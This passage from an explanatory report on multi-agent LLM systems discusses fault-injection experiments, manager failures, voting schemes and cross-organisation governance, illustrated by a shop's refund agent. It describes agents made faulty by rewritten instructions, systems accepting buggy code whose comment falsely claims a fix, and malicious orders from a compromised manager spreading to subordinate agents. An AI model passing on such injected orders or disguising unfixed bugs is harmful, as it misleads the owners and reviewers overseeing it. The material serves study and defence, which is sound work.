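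Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six systems. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. A faulty worker reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in one-way chains. The hierarchies' advantage over teams of equals is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion says hierarchies lost 9.2% and 12.1% under the two methods.

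Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the top agent seeing several answers to the same question, so one bad answer need not decide the outcome. The top agent worked properly in all of these tests. In a smaller comparison on 164 programming problems, they instead introduced faults into the agent that assigns the work.

| System | Score with a faulty worker | Score with a faulty task-giver |
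|---|---|---|
| Camel (two agents in conversation) | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| MetaGPT (five agents in a chain) | 26.8 | 22.0 |

The faulty task-givers did more damage, but the difference was only seven or eight problems in each system. Neither system is a hierarchy under the paper's classification. Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies but did not test one whose top agent was faulty. They also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

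Studies also trace ordinary failures to the manager. In CaptainAgent, another system in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 20% of the failed runs went wrong at the outset because the manager gave the group the wrong task. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examines failures in research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, and argues that the orchestrator is the main weakness. These findings do not show that a team would do better without a manager, because whoever makes many of the important decisions will also make many of the important mistakes.

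One remedy is to let workers object. Huang and colleagues tested this in a chain of three agents that write programs. A faulty coder cut the chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3. The score recovered to 70.7 when every agent was told to challenge the others' work, to 74.4 when an added inspector corrected messages, and to 75.0 with both. The faulty agent was again a worker, so the test doesn't show whether agents would challenge a superior as readily. Camel's worker had trouble recognising bad instructions, which Huang and colleagues attributed to its role of following them.

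An inspector also has to check the work itself, not claims about it. In one example, all six systems accepted faulty code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

A manager under an attacker's control is worse than a mistaken one because the attacker can choose the orders that do the most harm. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to trust what comes from the agent above them, and that malicious instructions can cause each agent that receives them to pass them on. The shop owner can limit the damage by giving the refund policy directly to every worker, so that each can check the manager's orders against it. Requiring the reviewer's approval for payments also helps, as long as the reviewer answers to the owner.

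### Dividing authority among several agents

Without a single manager, no one agent's mistake carries a manager's authority. Suppose three agents decide together whether to pay each refund, and each is independently wrong 5% of the time. If the majority decides, the group is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three must agree, the group is almost never wrong, but it reaches no decision on 14% of refunds, and the owner has to settle those cases or leave the customers waiting. Three copies of the same model would do less well because their mistakes would not be independent.

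Dividing authority can also leave gaps. When one task depends on another, a manager normally looks after the connection. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that teams without a manager may divide up the tasks but leave no agent responsible for these connections. Its mechanism assigns that responsibility explicitly, and it outperformed strong centralized and decentralized systems by up to 18.7 points in task performance. A team may therefore be able to make clear who is responsible for what, one of the main benefits of command, without putting one agent in charge of the rest.

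Electing the manager is a compromise, but it is a poor safeguard if the voters never remove anyone, as in the single-model groups that Seyedin and colleagues studied.

### Agents with no common superior

The shop's manager cannot give orders to the courier company's agent, and no agent or person has authority over both. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers changes if a customer sends an agent instead. The owner may therefore have the same problem without realising it, because the refund agent could be dealing with an agent that the owner does not govern.

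Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" for cases where organisations have agreed on common rules. They compare it to international aviation, where two national regulators can handle one flight because both follow a shared framework. The organisations have no common superior, but they agree in advance on much of what one would decide.

Two agents can follow the same message format and still misunderstand each other. If a shop's agent asks for proof of delivery by a "deadline", the courier's agent may think it must send the proof by then, while the shop means to receive it by then. Reid and colleagues recommend that the participants' agreement define such terms and specify whose interpretation prevails in a dispute. They also want the participants to test their agents together, share incident reports and plan how to respond to a data leak.

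Tracing an action across the boundary between organisations requires shared infrastructure. Each agent needs an identity that the other side can check and that leads back to a responsible organisation. Each organisation signs the records of what its own agents did, and any later tampering with the shared log has to be detectable. If the courier company signs a record saying that its agent delivered the kettle intact, the shop can hold the company to that statement in a dispute, although the signature doesn't prove the statement is true.

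Mistakes are harder to undo once another organisation has acted on them. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before a deal, and that either side's owner can then step in during a waiting period. The buying agent with the outdated limit would have done less harm under this rule, but every honest deal would also take longer.

Much of this infrastructure does not exist yet. Companies that sell agents may adopt incompatible standards, and Reid and colleagues report that no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making the companies' identity systems work together. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) objects more broadly that the protocols technology companies have proposed for connecting agents provide channels but do not settle what agents should communicate or make their interactions reliable. Sifakis treats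 the question of who can be held accountable for an agent's actions as a separate one about institutions.

An organisation does not even have an agreement to rely on when its agent deals with strangers' agents. Reid and colleagues advise treating any such agent as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems, because good behaviour in a few exchanges is easy to fake. The organisation can support voluntary public standards in the hope that others adopt them, or it can limit what its own agent is able to do. For example, it might restrict the refund agent to paying the card used to buy the kettle, whatever the customer's agent asks for.
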